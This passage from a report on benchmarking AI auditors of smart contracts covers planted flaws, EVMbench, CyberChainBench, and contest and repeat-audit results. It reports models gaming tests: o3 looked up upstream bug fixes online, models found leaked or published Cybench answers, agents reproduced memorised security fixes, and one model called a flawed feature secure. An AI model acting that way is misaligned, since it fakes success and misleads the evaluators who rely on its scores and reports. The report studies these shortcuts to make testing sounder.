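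Testers often plant flaws in open-source code, so a clean copy is available online. An auditor with internet access could download it, compare the two versions and go straight to the altered line. In late 2025, CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, described models doing something similar on SWE-bench Verified. In this benchmark, models repair old bugs in open-source software, and they had internet access so that they could install packages. In 2 of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 used it to find a newer version of the software and read how the bug had been fixed. CAISI caught no other model succeeding this way.

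Cutting off the internet does not fully prevent agents from finding answers. A repository usually includes its own history, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 searched that history and found later changes, but not the fix it needed. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, agents found an answer accidentally left in a configuration file. GPT-5 and o3 also found published solutions to some of the exercises online.

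Two tasks out of 498 would change a score by less than half a percentage point, but a repair benchmark understates the danger for tests with planted flaws. A model that looks up a fix still has to apply it, while an auditor that compares the planted copy with the original has nearly the whole answer. CAISI may also have missed some cases, because it used a language model to search records of past test runs and then had people confirm the successful ones. A model may also remember the clean version of a popular library from training, which would leave no record of a download.

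### Artificial bugs in bounty programmes

Planted flaws may also have a use outside testing, to get people to search harder. In a bug bounty programme, an organisation pays outsiders who find flaws in its software. Researchers deciding whether to take part have to weigh the effort of searching against the chance that there is no flaw to find. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes planting a flaw and offering a prize for that as well. The planted flaw certainly exists, and the organisation can choose how easy it is to find. The better odds attract more researchers, who may then find real flaws too.

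They illustrate the idea with two researchers and one possible real flaw. The flaw exists with probability 1/2, and if it does, each researcher who searches has a 1/2 chance of finding it. Finding it is worth 2 units to the organisation. Each researcher's cost of searching is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 unit. The organisation has 0.5 units for prizes. If it offers all of this for the real flaw, each researcher takes part with a probability of about 12%. Moving some of the money to an easy planted flaw can raise that probability to 22%. The chance that somebody finds the real flaw, if there is one, then rises from about 12% to 21%, and the organisation's expected gain after prizes rises from 0.088 to 0.111 units.

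In the model, one planted flaw is enough, because any money for planted flaws is best spent on the easiest one. Planting helps when the organisation values real flaws highly, real flaws are likely to exist, or the budget is small. In the example, it helps if the budget is below 16/17 of a unit.

These results come from a mathematical model, not a trial, and the model assumes that all participants look for every flaw. In practice, a researcher might collect the easy prize and stop searching. The incentive may also matter less for AI auditors, which can search cheaply and repeatedly. Gersbach and colleagues also propose that organisations give priority to reports from people who found the planted flaw, citing research showing that fewer than 25% of submissions to the major bounty platforms were valid. This benefit would matter more as AI-written reports multiply.

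The organisation would have to prove that it planted the flaw before the programme began. Otherwise, it could relabel a real discovery as a planted one and pay a smaller prize. One solution is to publish a cryptographic commitment to the altered code, which works like a sealed record, and open it at the end. A zero-knowledge proof could show from the start that the flaw exists without revealing where it is, but such proofs are still difficult to produce for practical software.

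### Designing a better test

Bundt and colleagues still see a use for planted flaws. They recommend studying the conditions that trigger real flaws and planting new ones with similarly complex conditions, including in parts of the program that sample inputs rarely reach. Just and colleagues suggest adding types of change based on the real flaws that mutants failed to match, such as swapping two arguments or calling a similar but wrong library function. For testers who want only difficult flaws, Andrews and colleagues recommend generating many flaws by fixed rules and discarding those that many tests catch, so that others can repeat the selection.

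Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues advise using several trigger mechanisms in the same evaluation to avoid leaving a recognisable trace. Migliaccio and colleagues planted flaws in smart contracts by changing one existing function, which looks more natural than adding new ones. They also required that the contract still do its job, which makes the flaw harder to spot by looking for broken behaviour.

In the bounty proposal by Gersbach and colleagues, a trusted party decides at random whether the organisation plants any flaws, and participants know only the probability. Testing AI auditors this way could keep the task from revealing that a flaw is present, so the auditor would have to consider that the code might be sound. Testers could also vary the number of flaws per program, as Paterson and colleagues did, so that the auditor would not know when to stop.

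Requiring a reproducer with each finding would let the tester recognise real flaws missing from the answer key. To guard against agents looking up answers, CAISI searches the records of each run for signs of cheating, and for one of its security benchmarks it uses a non-public version that includes private tasks. The safest test with planted flaws would use code that has never been public and give the agent no network access or project history.

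These measures don't show how much easier or harder planted flaws are to find than real ones. Measuring that requires code that contains both kinds, which Andrews and colleagues wished they had for all of their programs. If an auditor found 60% of the planted flaws and 30% of the known ones in the same library, the tester would have a measured value of 0.5 for *r* instead of an assumed value of 1. That value would apply only to that auditor and that kind of code, and known flaws may be easier to find than those nobody has found yet.

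## Smart-contract benchmarks built from past audits and attacks

Known flaws avoid the main weakness of planted ones because developers made them by accident. Smart contracts are a good source of known flaws because audit contests publish their findings and blockchains keep a permanent record of every attack.

### How EVMbench works

OpenAI, Paradigm and OtterSec released EVMbench in February 2026. Most of its flaws come from Code4rena, a platform that runs audit contests. Independent judges review what the contestants report, and Code4rena publishes the confirmed flaws with their severity and a recommended fix. The platform has hosted more than 450 audits, according to *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2026). EVMbench draws on 40 audits, including some of Tempo, a blockchain built for payments. Every flaw in the answer key is serious and could cause users to lose funds.

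The benchmark has three tasks. In the detection task, the AI auditor receives a repository in an isolated container without internet access and writes a report in one uninterrupted run. A judge model then compares the whole report with each known flaw in turn. According to Nethermind's *AuditAgent on EVMBench* (2026), a flaw counts as found only if the report describes the same underlying flaw, in the same path through the code, with the same fix, though the wording may differ. The score is recall, the share of known flaws found.

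A second detection score weights each flaw by the prize money awarded for it in the original audit. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* reports that the ten flaws with the largest prizes account for about 73% of the total weight. An auditor could therefore do well on this measure by finding a handful of flaws and missing the other hundred or so.

In the patching task, which covers 45 of the flaws, the agent edits the contract to remove the flaw. The contract's original tests must still pass, and an attack that used to work must fail. In the exploitation task, which covers 24 flaws, the agent must take the funds from a contract on a private test blockchain. A program then checks the balances and gives partial credit if the agent took only some of the funds. Neither task relies on a judge to assess a written report.

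The published number of flaws in EVMbench was 120 at launch, and Peng and colleagues used that version, but OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now gives 117. It also gives the best exploitation score as 71.0%, down from 72.2% at launch. OpenAI does not explain either change. The scores are consistent with the removal of one of the 24 exploitation flaws, since 72.2% of 24 is 17.33 points and 71.0% of 23 is 16.33. The same removal would explain why two versions of the EVMbench paper give different scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, because 62.5% is 15 out of 24 and 65.2% is 15 out of 23. These differences are too small to affect any conclusion here.

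### Launch scores and the effect of hints

When EVMbench launched, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score, 45.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex led the other two tasks, with 41.5% on patching and 72.2% on exploitation. Models had improved quickly at exploitation. Paradigm's announcement, *EVMbench* (Yukseloglu, 2026), reports that the top models could exploit fewer than 20% of the critical flaws from Code4rena when the project began. All of these scores are for models from early 2026 or before, which newer ones have since replaced.

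Agents exploited a larger share of flaws than they found, even though an attacker has to find a flaw before using it. This is partly because the exploitation task uses a smaller, selected set of flaws and has a clearer goal. OpenAI notes that an agent trying to drain a contract can keep going until the money is gone, whereas an agent writing an audit report sometimes stops after one finding. When Peng and colleagues reran the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 found at least one flaw in 30 of the 40 repositories but only 57 of the 120 flaws, which is consistent with agents stopping early.

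The benchmark's creators gave the agents hints to learn which step limited their performance. GPT-5.2's exploitation score rose from 62.5% to 76.4% when it was told which mechanism was broken, and to 95.8% with further hints related to the grading. Its patching score was 90.2% with the hint about the mechanism. The creators concluded that the main bottleneck is finding the flaw rather than fixing or exploiting it.

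The patching result supports that conclusion well. The exploitation result is weaker evidence, because 19 of the 33 points gained came only after hints about the grading. An agent that knows where the flaw is but still falls short has some other difficulty, such as working out a sequence of transactions or understanding what counts as success.

### What a recall score leaves out

An AI auditor that found 57 of EVMbench's 120 flaws would score 47.5% whether it filed 100 reports or 2,000, even though a developer would have to read every report.

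OpenAI says EVMbench does not penalise extra reports because there is no reliable way to tell whether a flaw reported only by the agent is a false alarm or a real flaw that the human auditors missed. The answer key also leaves out everything below high severity, so a correct report of a moderate flaw would look like a false alarm too. Nethermind, a security company that sells an AI auditor, concludes that nobody can calculate a false-alarm rate from EVMbench. A tester could still estimate one by having experts check a sample of the unmatched reports. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (2026), which ran agents on EVMbench with and without added auditing instructions, does list a "disclosure precision" beside the detection score. The reliability of such a figure depends on how unmatched reports are classified.

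The lack of a penalty matters most for the scores that vendors publish. In April 2026, Nethermind announced that its AuditAgent had found 67% of the flaws, against 47% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 38% for GPT-5.2. The company tested all 40 repositories and did not pick favourable ones afterwards. But three of them were also in its internal benchmark, so its developers may have been able to tune the tool on them. The baseline is also uncertain, because GPT-5.2 scored at most 28.3% when Peng and colleagues tested it.

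AuditAgent checks its own findings and discards those it has too little confidence in. This filter lowered recall from 74% to 67%, discarding about eight real flaws in the answer key. Nethermind doesn't report how many false alarms the filter removed or the tool's precision, so readers can't judge whether the filter was worth the lost recall. Yet the company argues that recall-only benchmarks understate the burden of using a tool. It supports a different benchmark, SCABench, which includes all the findings from each audit, so testers can also measure precision.

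The flaws in EVMbench may also be easier than they sound. Human auditors found every flaw in the answer key, although Dria, another vendor, describes them as issues that slip past teams of experienced auditors. OpenAI adds that many widely used contracts have had much more scrutiny than contest code, so the flaws left in them may be harder to exploit.

### Errors in the answer key

At least four of the flaws in EVMbench's key cannot be exploited, according to OpenZeppelin (2026), a security firm that maintains a standard library of contract code. In each case, the key overlooked a protection that was already in place:

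- One entry claims that a user could withdraw more than their share from a pool by calling the withdrawal function again before the first call finishes. Every repeated call still reduces the user's balance, and the whole transaction fails if the balance is too small.
- Another claims that a payment voucher signed for one network would work on a second. The signature already covers the network's identity.
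- A third depends on a subtraction that goes below zero and wraps around to a huge number. The contract uses a version of Solidity that stops the transaction when this happens.
- The last claims that a user could cancel an order twice and collect two refunds. The first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the function rejects orders that have no owner.

With errors like these in the key, an auditor that examines the withdrawal function and correctly concludes that it is safe loses a point, while one that flags it because it resembles a textbook flaw gains one. Four flaws out of 120 are worth 3.3 percentage points. Removing them from the key would change Claude Opus 4.6's score from 47.5% (57 out of 120) to between 45.7% and 49.1%, depending on how many of the four it had reported. That is a small change for the leader, but four flaws separate sixth place from fourteenth in the ranking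 by Peng and colleagues.

OpenZeppelin checked only audits dated after August 2025, so the rest of the answer key may contain more errors. But the error rate it found is a poor guide to the whole benchmark, because all four disputed entries come from the Tempo audits. Contest judges had already reviewed the Code4rena findings, which is a reason to expect fewer mistakes among them, although OpenZeppelin warns that contest findings also need expert review.

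In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledges that the grading is imperfect but does not discuss the four entries that OpenZeppelin disputed. The later reduction from 120 flaws to 117 may have been a partial response to such criticism. The change in scores suggests that GPT-5.3-Codex had exploited one of the removed flaws, which would be strange if that flaw could not be exploited.

### Contamination by published reports

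Cutting off internet access during the test does not help if the model read the audit report in training. OpenZeppelin gives a training cutoff of May 2025 for Claude Opus 4.6 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, while most of the benchmark's audits took place in 2024 and 2025. Peng and colleagues estimate that about 36 of the 40 repositories come from before August 2025. The benchmark's files contain a marker that lets AI companies exclude them from future training data, but the original reports have been public for much longer and don't contain it. *On the Shoulders of Giants* recommends Code4rena reports for training language models as well as for testing them.

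None of this proves that the models remembered the answers, and Peng and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of it. Remembering is hard to detect in an audit because a model that recalls a published finding would write much the same report as one that works it out.

Memorisation is easier to detect when the model has to write code. In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) examined AI agents that had to write secure code for open-source projects. Some answers reproduced long comments from the official fix word for word, or cited the catalogue number of a vulnerability that the task had never mentioned. Compagna confirmed 182 cases of cheating, 137 of which involved fixes remembered from training. After a re-evaluation that accounted for cheating and corrected some scoring errors, the share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 solved securely in Claude Code fell from 23.5% to 14.5%. The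 tasks did not involve smart contracts, but the results show that models can memorise security fixes in detail and that this can have a large effect on scores.

Renaming variables and reorganising the code might stop a model from recognising a project, and Compagna is exploring this with the benchmark's creators. But renaming can remove information that is useful in an audit, as in the experiment by Susan and colleagues. The cleaner solution is to test models on flaws that became public after their training ended.

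### Attacks from after the training cutoff

Peng and colleagues, one of whom co-founded the security firm BlockSec, did this with 22 attacks on live contracts. Each attack took place after mid-February 2026, relied on a single flaw and caused confirmed losses. The researchers also reran EVMbench with 26 combinations of model, scaffold and reasoning setting, compared with 14 in the original.

In the retest of EVMbench's detection task, the best score was close to the original, with Claude Opus 4.6 finding 47.5% of the flaws, compared with 45.6% at launch. Results below the top score changed a great deal. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came last with 16.7%, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came fourth with 35.0%. More reasoning did not reliably help, as GPT-5.3-Codex scored 27.5% on its low reasoning setting and 22.5% on high. Most configurations had only one run, so differences of a few points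 may be chance.

The exploitation scores were harder to reproduce. GPT-5.3-Codex, which had scored 72.2% at launch, scored 49.7% at best, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 61.1%. Peng and colleagues accessed the models through an intermediary service instead of the companies' own, which they acknowledge might have affected the results.

All 26 combinations found the flaw in one repository. Peng and colleagues describe the easiest flaws as familiar types, such as a missing permission check. In the repository for a wallet called Sequence, no combination found either of two flaws in how the wallet checks signatures. Claude Opus 4.6 listed the feature that contained one of them as secure. This is worse than not mentioning the feature, because a developer could easily take the statement as reassurance.

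The researchers tested how well eight combinations detected the flaws behind the 22 recent attacks. Claude Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of 20 cases, or 65%, and GPT-5.3-Codex in 13 of 22 (the totals differ because some runs failed for technical reasons). Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools, which had come second on EVMbench, came last with 6 of 20. All or nearly all of the combinations found six of the flaws, and none found four others. The difficult flaws usually involved several contracts, or assumptions about how an outside service would behave.

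Claude Opus 4.6 therefore did better on flaws it could not have seen in training than on flaws it might have seen. EVMbench could still be contaminated, because the two sets differ in other ways. Finding one flaw in a known contract is a smaller search problem than finding several in a repository, and the flaws that attackers choose may be easier to spot than those that win contest prizes. The sample is also small, and finding 13 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 43% to 82%.

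Five agents tried to exploit the flaws, and none of their 110 attempts succeeded. An attempt counted only if it made a profit. Each agent had up to six hours per attack and a copy of the blockchain as it stood just before the real attack, but no hints. According to Peng and colleagues, the agents often lacked knowledge of the other contracts involved, gave up after repeated failures or could not assemble the necessary sequence of steps. In separate detection runs, the same five models had found the flaw in 52 of 103 graded cases.

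Peng and colleagues argue that this contradicts the claim that discovery is the main bottleneck. For these attacks it does, since the agents found about half of the flaws and profited from none. But the researchers did not repeat the hint experiment on the 22 attacks, so we can't tell how many attempts would have succeeded if the agents had known where the flaw was. The tests also differ in their standards, since EVMbench runs its exploitation task on a clean test blockchain, sometimes with simplified stand-ins for outside contracts, and gives partial credit.

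The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* (2026), a news report on the re-evaluation, includes no reply from OpenAI or Paradigm. OpenAI concedes part of the point in its announcement, which lists the clean blockchain among the benchmark's limitations and states that EVMbench does not represent the full difficulty of real contracts.

If, to get rid of false alarms, an audit team had required a working exploit with every finding from these five models, it would probably have discarded all 52 correct detections as well. That rule works only when the auditor is about as good at proving flaws as at finding them, and the two skills do not always go together. On EVMbench, Gemini 3 Pro was last at detection but tied for fourth at exploitation, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was fourth at detection and tenth at exploitation.

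### CyberChainBench

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on a larger collection of 541 real attacks from 2020 to 2026, and it separates the skills more clearly. The agents work with the blockchain as it stood at the time of each attack. They have to fetch the contract's code themselves, and for about a fifth of the contracts only the compiled form is public.

For detection, an agent receives the contract's address and must name the function that needs fixing and classify the flaw as one of five types: price manipulation, accounting error, access control, reentrancy (in which a contract can be called again before it has finished updating its records) or missing input validation. It scores a point only if both answers match the key. Matching against a key removes the need for a judge model but makes the score depend on the labels. The most common mistake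 was to classify an accounting error as price manipulation, and the two overlap when faulty arithmetic affects a price. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the answer key, and the researchers corrected 141 inconsistencies in the labels in a manual review.

GPT-5.5 named the right function in 50.8% of cases and the right type of flaw in 56.4%. It got both right in only 37.5%, which was the best score of the ten combinations. Always answering "accounting error" would give the right type 32% of the time. Every contract in the collection has a flaw, so the test does not measure false alarms on sound code.

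For exploitation, the agent is told the vulnerable function and the type of flaw, so a failure to find the flaw does not count against it twice. The score is the agent's profit as a percentage of the original attacker's, capped at 100% and averaged over 200 cases. For patching, the agent also receives a record of the attack. The patched contract must stop the attack and still process past transactions from ordinary users. Only 94 cases qualified for patching, mainly because most contracts cannot be upgraded. Four of the ten combinations show how uneven the skills are.

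| Model and scaffold | Detection | Exploitation | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 37.5% | 43.7% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 37.2% | 20.2% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 33.8% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenCode | 22.6% | 36.6% | 7.4% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was almost level with GPT-5.5 at finding flaws but scored less than half as high at exploiting them, even when told where they were. DeepSeek V4 Pro was much weaker than Gemini at finding flaws but much stronger at exploiting them. Teams might therefore choose different models depending on whether they want to find flaws or confirm them.

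The 110 failures contrast with the exploitation scores of Huang and colleagues, who used newer models and told them where to look. Many of the attacks they tested had also been public for years, with working reproductions. The age of the attacks does not fully explain the difference, because Claude Opus 4.7 still scored 38.8% on those from 2025 or later. The zero that Peng and colleagues recorded in early 2026 applies to particular models under strict conditions and does not establish a lasting limit.

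Huang and colleagues looked for contamination by comparing the 455 attacks from before 2025 with the 86 that came later. Detection was lower on the later group, falling from 36.3% to 20.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 39.1% to 26.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Exploitation fell less, from 44.9% to 38.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. One would expect this pattern from partial memorisation, since an article about an old attack often names the type of flaw and the function, which is enough for the detection task but not for writing a working exploit.

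Huang and colleagues describe the later attacks as falling after every model's training cutoff, but OpenZeppelin puts the cutoffs of two models they tested, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, in August and May 2025 respectively. The dividing line is therefore too early for these two models. Their training data could include reports of some attacks from early 2025, in which case the comparison would understate the effect of memorisation. Newer attacks may also be harder because developers have learned to avoid the older mistakes. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations, and the better results on new attacks in the study by Peng and colleagues are a reason not to attribute the whole drop to memorisation.

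Patching was the hardest of the three tasks. The best score in the paper's summary is GPT-5.5's 23.4%, although one breakdown gives the older GPT-5.2 24.5% and another gives it 17.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of the patches also let ordinary transactions through. A test that checked only whether the attacks failed would have ranked this model first, even though a contract that prevents theft by rejecting everyone is useless.

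These scores are far below the 90.2% that GPT-5.2 reached on EVMbench's patching task when told which mechanism was broken, even though the agents in CyberChainBench were given the function, the type of flaw and a record of the attack. The two benchmarks use different contracts, and CyberChainBench allows only 30 minutes. It also checks each patch against real transactions, whereas EVMbench relies on the project's own tests, which may not cover everything users do. An agent that knows where a flaw is may therefore pass a test suite but still fail to repair a contract that people are using.

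## Blind repeat audits and audit contests

In a blind repeat audit, an AI auditor reviews a project without access to the report that experts wrote on it. This is closer to a paid audit than a benchmark like EVMbench is. In an audit contest, the AI auditor competes with people on code that is still under review, so the answers can't have been in any model's training data.

A blind repeat audit uses the human report as its answer key, even though human auditors miss flaws too. In a contest, somebody usually checks the AI auditor's findings before submitting them, so the result partly reflects that person's skill. In 29 audits, Nethermind's auditors finished their manual review and then ran AuditAgent to look for anything they had missed. This tests what a tool adds to a human audit, while a blind repeat audit tests how much of the human audit a tool could replace.

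### Dedaub's eight repeat audits

The security firm Dedaub repeated eight of its own past audits with AI agents and published the results in November 2026. Mansouri, in *AI Smart Contract Audit*, reports that six of the projects were in Solidity, one was for the TON blockchain, and one was in Move, a language used on the Sui blockchain. The projects ranged from a few hundred lines of code to more than 12,000. Each original audit had taken two to four people between 4 and 30 working days. Together, the original reports listed 61 serious flaws (those rated medium or above).

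The agents received no hints. A language model matched their findings with the human reports. Dedaub's staff then went through each agent's ten most severe findings per audit and reviewed by hand any rated medium or above. The simplest setup was a flagship model with one short prompt. Others added checklists or had a model sort through the output of security scanners. The most elaborate were Dedaub's own pipelines, which map the project, search for flaws in parallel and try to prove each one before reporting it.

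Dedaub ran the test in June 2026 and again about four months later with newer models. On the six Solidity audits, which contained 22 serious flaws, the median setup found 23% in the first round and 45% in the second. The share found by at least one agent rose from 59% to 73%. The agents often found different flaws, so a team could find more flaws by running several agents, but it would have to read all of their reports.

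Across all eight audits, the agents together found 32 of the 61 flaws, or 52%. They also found 16 serious flaws that the human auditors had missed.

| Severity | In the human reports | Of these, found by at least one agent | Found only by agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| High | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 | 14 |
| Total | 61 | 32 | 16 |

The agents did much better on critical and high flaws than on medium ones. Mansouri explains that the medium flaws the agents miss tend to involve business logic, accounting or the project's specification, where the code can look normal and still do the wrong thing.

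The programming language may also be part of the explanation. The agents found only 9 of the 28 flaws in the Move audit, up from 3 in June, compared with 23 of the 33 in the other seven audits. Without the Move audit, their combined score rises from 52% to 70%. Of the 29 flaws they missed, 24 were medium, and at least 14 of those were in the Move audit, since the other audits had only 10 missed flaws in total. The low score on medium flaws may therefore partly reflect the models' weakness in a less common language.

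### Plain models and pipelines

In June, the best purpose-built agent found 40% of the serious flaws in the Solidity audits, and a plain model found 23%. In the second round, the best agent found 60% and a plain model found 45%. With a single prompt, Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra now beats the best pipeline from June, and Mansouri attributes most of that gain to the models themselves.

He also concludes that the gap between plain models and pipelines is closing, but the evidence for this is weaker. The gap shrank by only two percentage points, from 17 to 15, and a single flaw out of 22 is worth 4.5 points. The best pipeline found about 1.7 times as many flaws as a plain model in June and 1.3 times as many in the second round. But it also left 22% fewer flaws undetected in June and 27% fewer in the second round, which would suggest that its advantage grew slightly. The heaviest pipeline,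 which scored highest, had also been rerun on only four of the six Solidity audits, so its 60% and the plain model's 45% probably don't cover the same flaws.

That pipeline cost about $756 per 10,000 lines of code, compared with $13 to $22 for a single prompt. For the same money, a team could run the single prompt more than 30 times. Dedaub ran each agent only once, so its results don't show whether those repeated runs would find as much as one run of the pipeline. Both options cost much less than hiring several experts for a week or more.

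### The human report as an incomplete answer key

On average, 4.5 of an agent's ten most severe findings in each audit were already in the human report, and about 1.1 were real serious flaws that the auditors had missed. Dedaub would have counted these missed flaws as false alarms if it had relied on the report alone. The agents rated the remaining findings as low-severity or informational. The breakdown has no category for false alarms, so it doesn't give the agents' precision.

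Counting the newly found flaws also narrows the gap between the agents and the human auditors. Against the original answer key, the auditors score 100% by definition and the agents 52%. The 16 new flaws bring the total to 77, of which the auditors found 61 (79%) and the agents 48 (62%). Of the 53 medium-severity flaws, the auditors found 39 and the agents 29. The agents' results combine the findings of many agents, most of which found much less individually, while the auditors' results come from one human team per project.

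Some flaws probably escaped everyone. The error-seeding formula gives a rough estimate of how many if the 61 flaws in the human reports take the place of planted ones. The agents found 32 of those and 16 others, so the human reports missed an estimated 16 × 61 / 32, or about 30, serious flaws. About 14 of them would still be unfound. Calculating separately for each severity level raises the number still unfound to about 23, because the agents found a smaller share of the medium flaws. Both estimates assume that agents find the flaws people missed as easily as the ones people found. The missed flaws are probably harder to find, in which case the true number is higher.

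An old report is likely to be an especially incomplete answer key. The audit firm zkSecurity argues that a three-year-old audit is almost worthless in most cases, even if the code has not changed, because the security field has changed so much. The firm has a reason to say so because it sells audits, but auditors can't look for types of flaw that nobody has described yet. Dedaub's eight audits all date from before its auditors used AI. The study therefore compares people alone with AI alone, and Mansouri points out that it can't show what they would achieve together.

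The sample is also small. Finding 10 of 22 flaws is compatible with a true detection rate from about 27% to 65%, and single runs can't show how much an agent's results vary. The improvement since June is more reliable than either score because both rounds used the same code. However, Dedaub publishes audit reports on its website, and if these eight are among them, the newer models may be more likely to have been trained on them.

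Dedaub also has a commercial interest in the answer, because it sells human audits and Mansouri concludes that AI agents can't yet audit a contract on their own. The same firm wrote the answer key and judged the new findings, but it did publish 16 serious flaws that its own staff had missed. Mansouri's main argument doesn't depend on the exact percentages. A bug bounty hunter needs to find only one serious flaw in any project, while an auditor has to find as many as possible in a particular project and judge whether it is ready to deploy.

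### SPECA in the Fusaka contest

Independent teams write Ethereum's clients, the programs that run the network, from the same specification. Before the Fusaka upgrade in December 2025, the Ethereum Foundation invited outsiders to look for flaws in the clients. The contest lasted 28 days and attracted more than 510 participants, according to Sherlock, the platform that hosted it. The code had already been through extensive internal review. The judges accepted 4 findings of high severity, 2 of medium and 8 of low, as well as 85 informational ones.

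One entry came from SPECA, an AI auditor that starts from the specification instead of the code (Kamba and Sannai, 2026). A language model first collects statements in the specification that contain words such as "must" or "should", and gives each requirement an identifier. It then finds the code in each client that ought to meet the requirement and builds a checklist. The agent checks whether that code exists, is correct and covers unusual cases. When a check fails in one client, the agent looks for the same mistake in the others.

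Comparing clients in this way produced 13 of SPECA's 17 valid findings. Checking a client directly against the specification produced three, and generated tests produced one. Because SPECA compares each client with the specification, it can catch a mistake that all the clients share, which ordinary comparison testing can't do because it gives several clients the same input and looks for different results. Kamba and Sannai attribute the 13 findings to different teams misreading the same ambiguous text, perhaps more often now that they use similar AI coding tools.

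SPECA's team submitted 54 reports, of which 17 (31.5%) were valid, compared with 27.6% for the contest as a whole. That is only two or three more valid reports than the other entrants' success rate would have produced. Sixteen of the valid reports were informational and one was low severity. SPECA found none of the high- or medium-severity flaws. Kamba and Sannai count seven of these, one more than Sherlock does, and attribute four of the misses to overlooked details or unstated assumptions in the specification, two to timing and one to an external library.

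Only 5 of the 37 invalid reports analyzed the code incorrectly. Another 8 repeated known problems, 3 were out of scope, and 21 relied on wrong assumptions about whom to trust. An Ethereum node runs two clients that exchange data. The researchers' prompts treated one of them as a possible attacker, but the contest rules treated it as trusted. A person spent about 10 minutes checking each report and another 30 preparing those that went further, but this didn't solve the problem, because a reviewer who shares the agent's assumption will approve the same mistaken reports.

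### SPECA's results after the contest

After the contest, Kamba and Sannai added an explicit list of which parties to trust and reran SPECA on six of the clients. They counted a match only if SPECA identified the same type of flaw, in the same part of the code, with the same cause. By this strict standard, it found 3 of the 11 flaws rated low severity or above, a recall of 27.3%. It found two of the three high-severity flaws, neither of the two medium ones, and one of the six low ones.

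Kamba and Sannai calculate that this result would have beaten 49 of 51 contestants. The comparison is unfair to the contestants, who had to find flaws during the contest, while SPECA's developers had already studied what it missed. The paper's abstract describes the 11 flaws as high-impact, although the judges rated six of them low.

*Beyond Code Reasoning* (Kamba, Murakami and Sannai, 2026) tested a later version on ten pieces of software from the contest, and it did much better. For each security property derived from the specification, the agent tries to build an argument that the code satisfies it, and reports a possible flaw where the argument fails. In earlier experiments, when a model was simply asked to find bugs, 88% of its reports were false alarms. The new version first reported 102 possible flaws. A filter then discarded those in unused code, those that required the attacker to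 be a trusted party and those outside the contest's scope. Of the 72 that remained, 24 were false alarms, and 19 matched flaws that the judges had rated low severity or above. Most of the others were minor problems.

This version found eight of the 15 rated flaws using only automatically generated properties. It found all 15 when the researchers added seven handwritten properties, which cover exactly the flaws that the automatic ones missed. The researchers ran the experiment after the judges had published their results. The perfect score shows that SPECA can check a rule once somebody has stated it. The score of eight is a better guide to what it could find alone, though even that result relied on lessons from the contest.

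### A flaw that an expert audit missed

One flaw from the contest shows that an expert report can be an incomplete answer key. Fusaka relies on libraries that check proofs about blocks of data in batches, using a random-looking challenge computed by hashing the inputs. In July 2025, the Ethereum Foundation hired two zkSecurity consultants to review these libraries for four weeks. zkSecurity's *Audit of PeerDAS KZG libraries* (2025) lists a high-severity soundness bug in the Go library, where the hash left out the proofs. It lists no flaw in how the C library, c-kzg-4844, computed its challenge, although that code was in scope.

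In October, Aikido (2025) described such a flaw. The C library removed duplicates from a list of commitments, which are short values that stand for the data, but then used the original list to compute the challenge. The developers have fixed it. According to Aikido, the flaw affected versions 2.0.0 to 2.1.4, which probably include the one zkSecurity reviewed. If so, an AI auditor's report of the flaw would have been counted as a false alarm in a blind repeat of that audit. The consultants knew about this type of error, since they had caught a similar one in the Go library.

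At least one contest entrant appears to have already reported the flaw in the C library that Kamba, Murakami and Sannai present as missed by every entrant and found by SPECA. The earlier SPECA paper lists a high-severity contest finding about a weak challenge in the same function, and its wording fits Aikido's description. The entrant's finding would be a different one only if the function had two separate flaws of this kind.

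### Octane's contest entry

The security company Octane entered the same contest with an AI tool and a pseudonymous researcher, Guhu, who reviewed what the tool flagged. According to DL News' *AI-powered audit uncovers ‘high-severity’ bug in Ethereum software*, they submitted 17 issues, and the client teams fixed 16 of them. They finished fourth, ahead of SPECA's entry in sixth, and earned $70,633.

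These figures come from Octane and measure the tool and the researcher together. Nobody has published how many reports Guhu rejected. Baxevanis (2026) reports in *The triage is the product* that most candidates from the Ethereum Foundation's own agents are wrong, duplicate or out of scope, so Octane's tool may have flagged far more than 17. Octane also called nine of its issues severe. Sherlock counted only six high and medium flaws in the whole contest, so Octane must have been using "severe" more loosely than the judges would.

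Finishing fourth doesn't measure recall either, because the contest also rewarded speed. It paid double the normal rate for valid reports in the first week and one and a half times the normal rate in the second, which favoured AI tools because they can search quickly. The organisers wanted early reports because the developers needed time to fix the flaws before the upgrade.

Octane's best-known finding, separate from the 17, was a flaw in Nethermind, a client that nearly 40% of Ethereum's validators use. ForkLog's *AI Audit Uncovers Critical Bug in Ethereum Client* traces the flaw to a missing check that two lengths were equal. An attacker could have used the flaw to stop those validators from producing blocks. Octane submitted it to the Ethereum Foundation's bug bounty programme, and the developers fixed it before anyone exploited it. The Foundation paid Octane $50,000.

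AI auditors without a specialised scaffold have done far worse in contests, at least by one competitor's account. Cecuro (2026), which sells its own AI auditor, ran five Claude Opus 4.6 agents in Claude Code on three live contests, with no custom tools or specialised prompts, and reported that none of their 93 findings was valid. The same model found 45.6% of the flaws in EVMbench at the benchmark's launch. Those flaws also come mostly from contests, but the benchmark's scoring doesn't count false alarms, and its answers were already public. Cecuro benefits from making general-purpose models look bad, and Dedaub's second round suggests that a plain model from late 2026 would do better.

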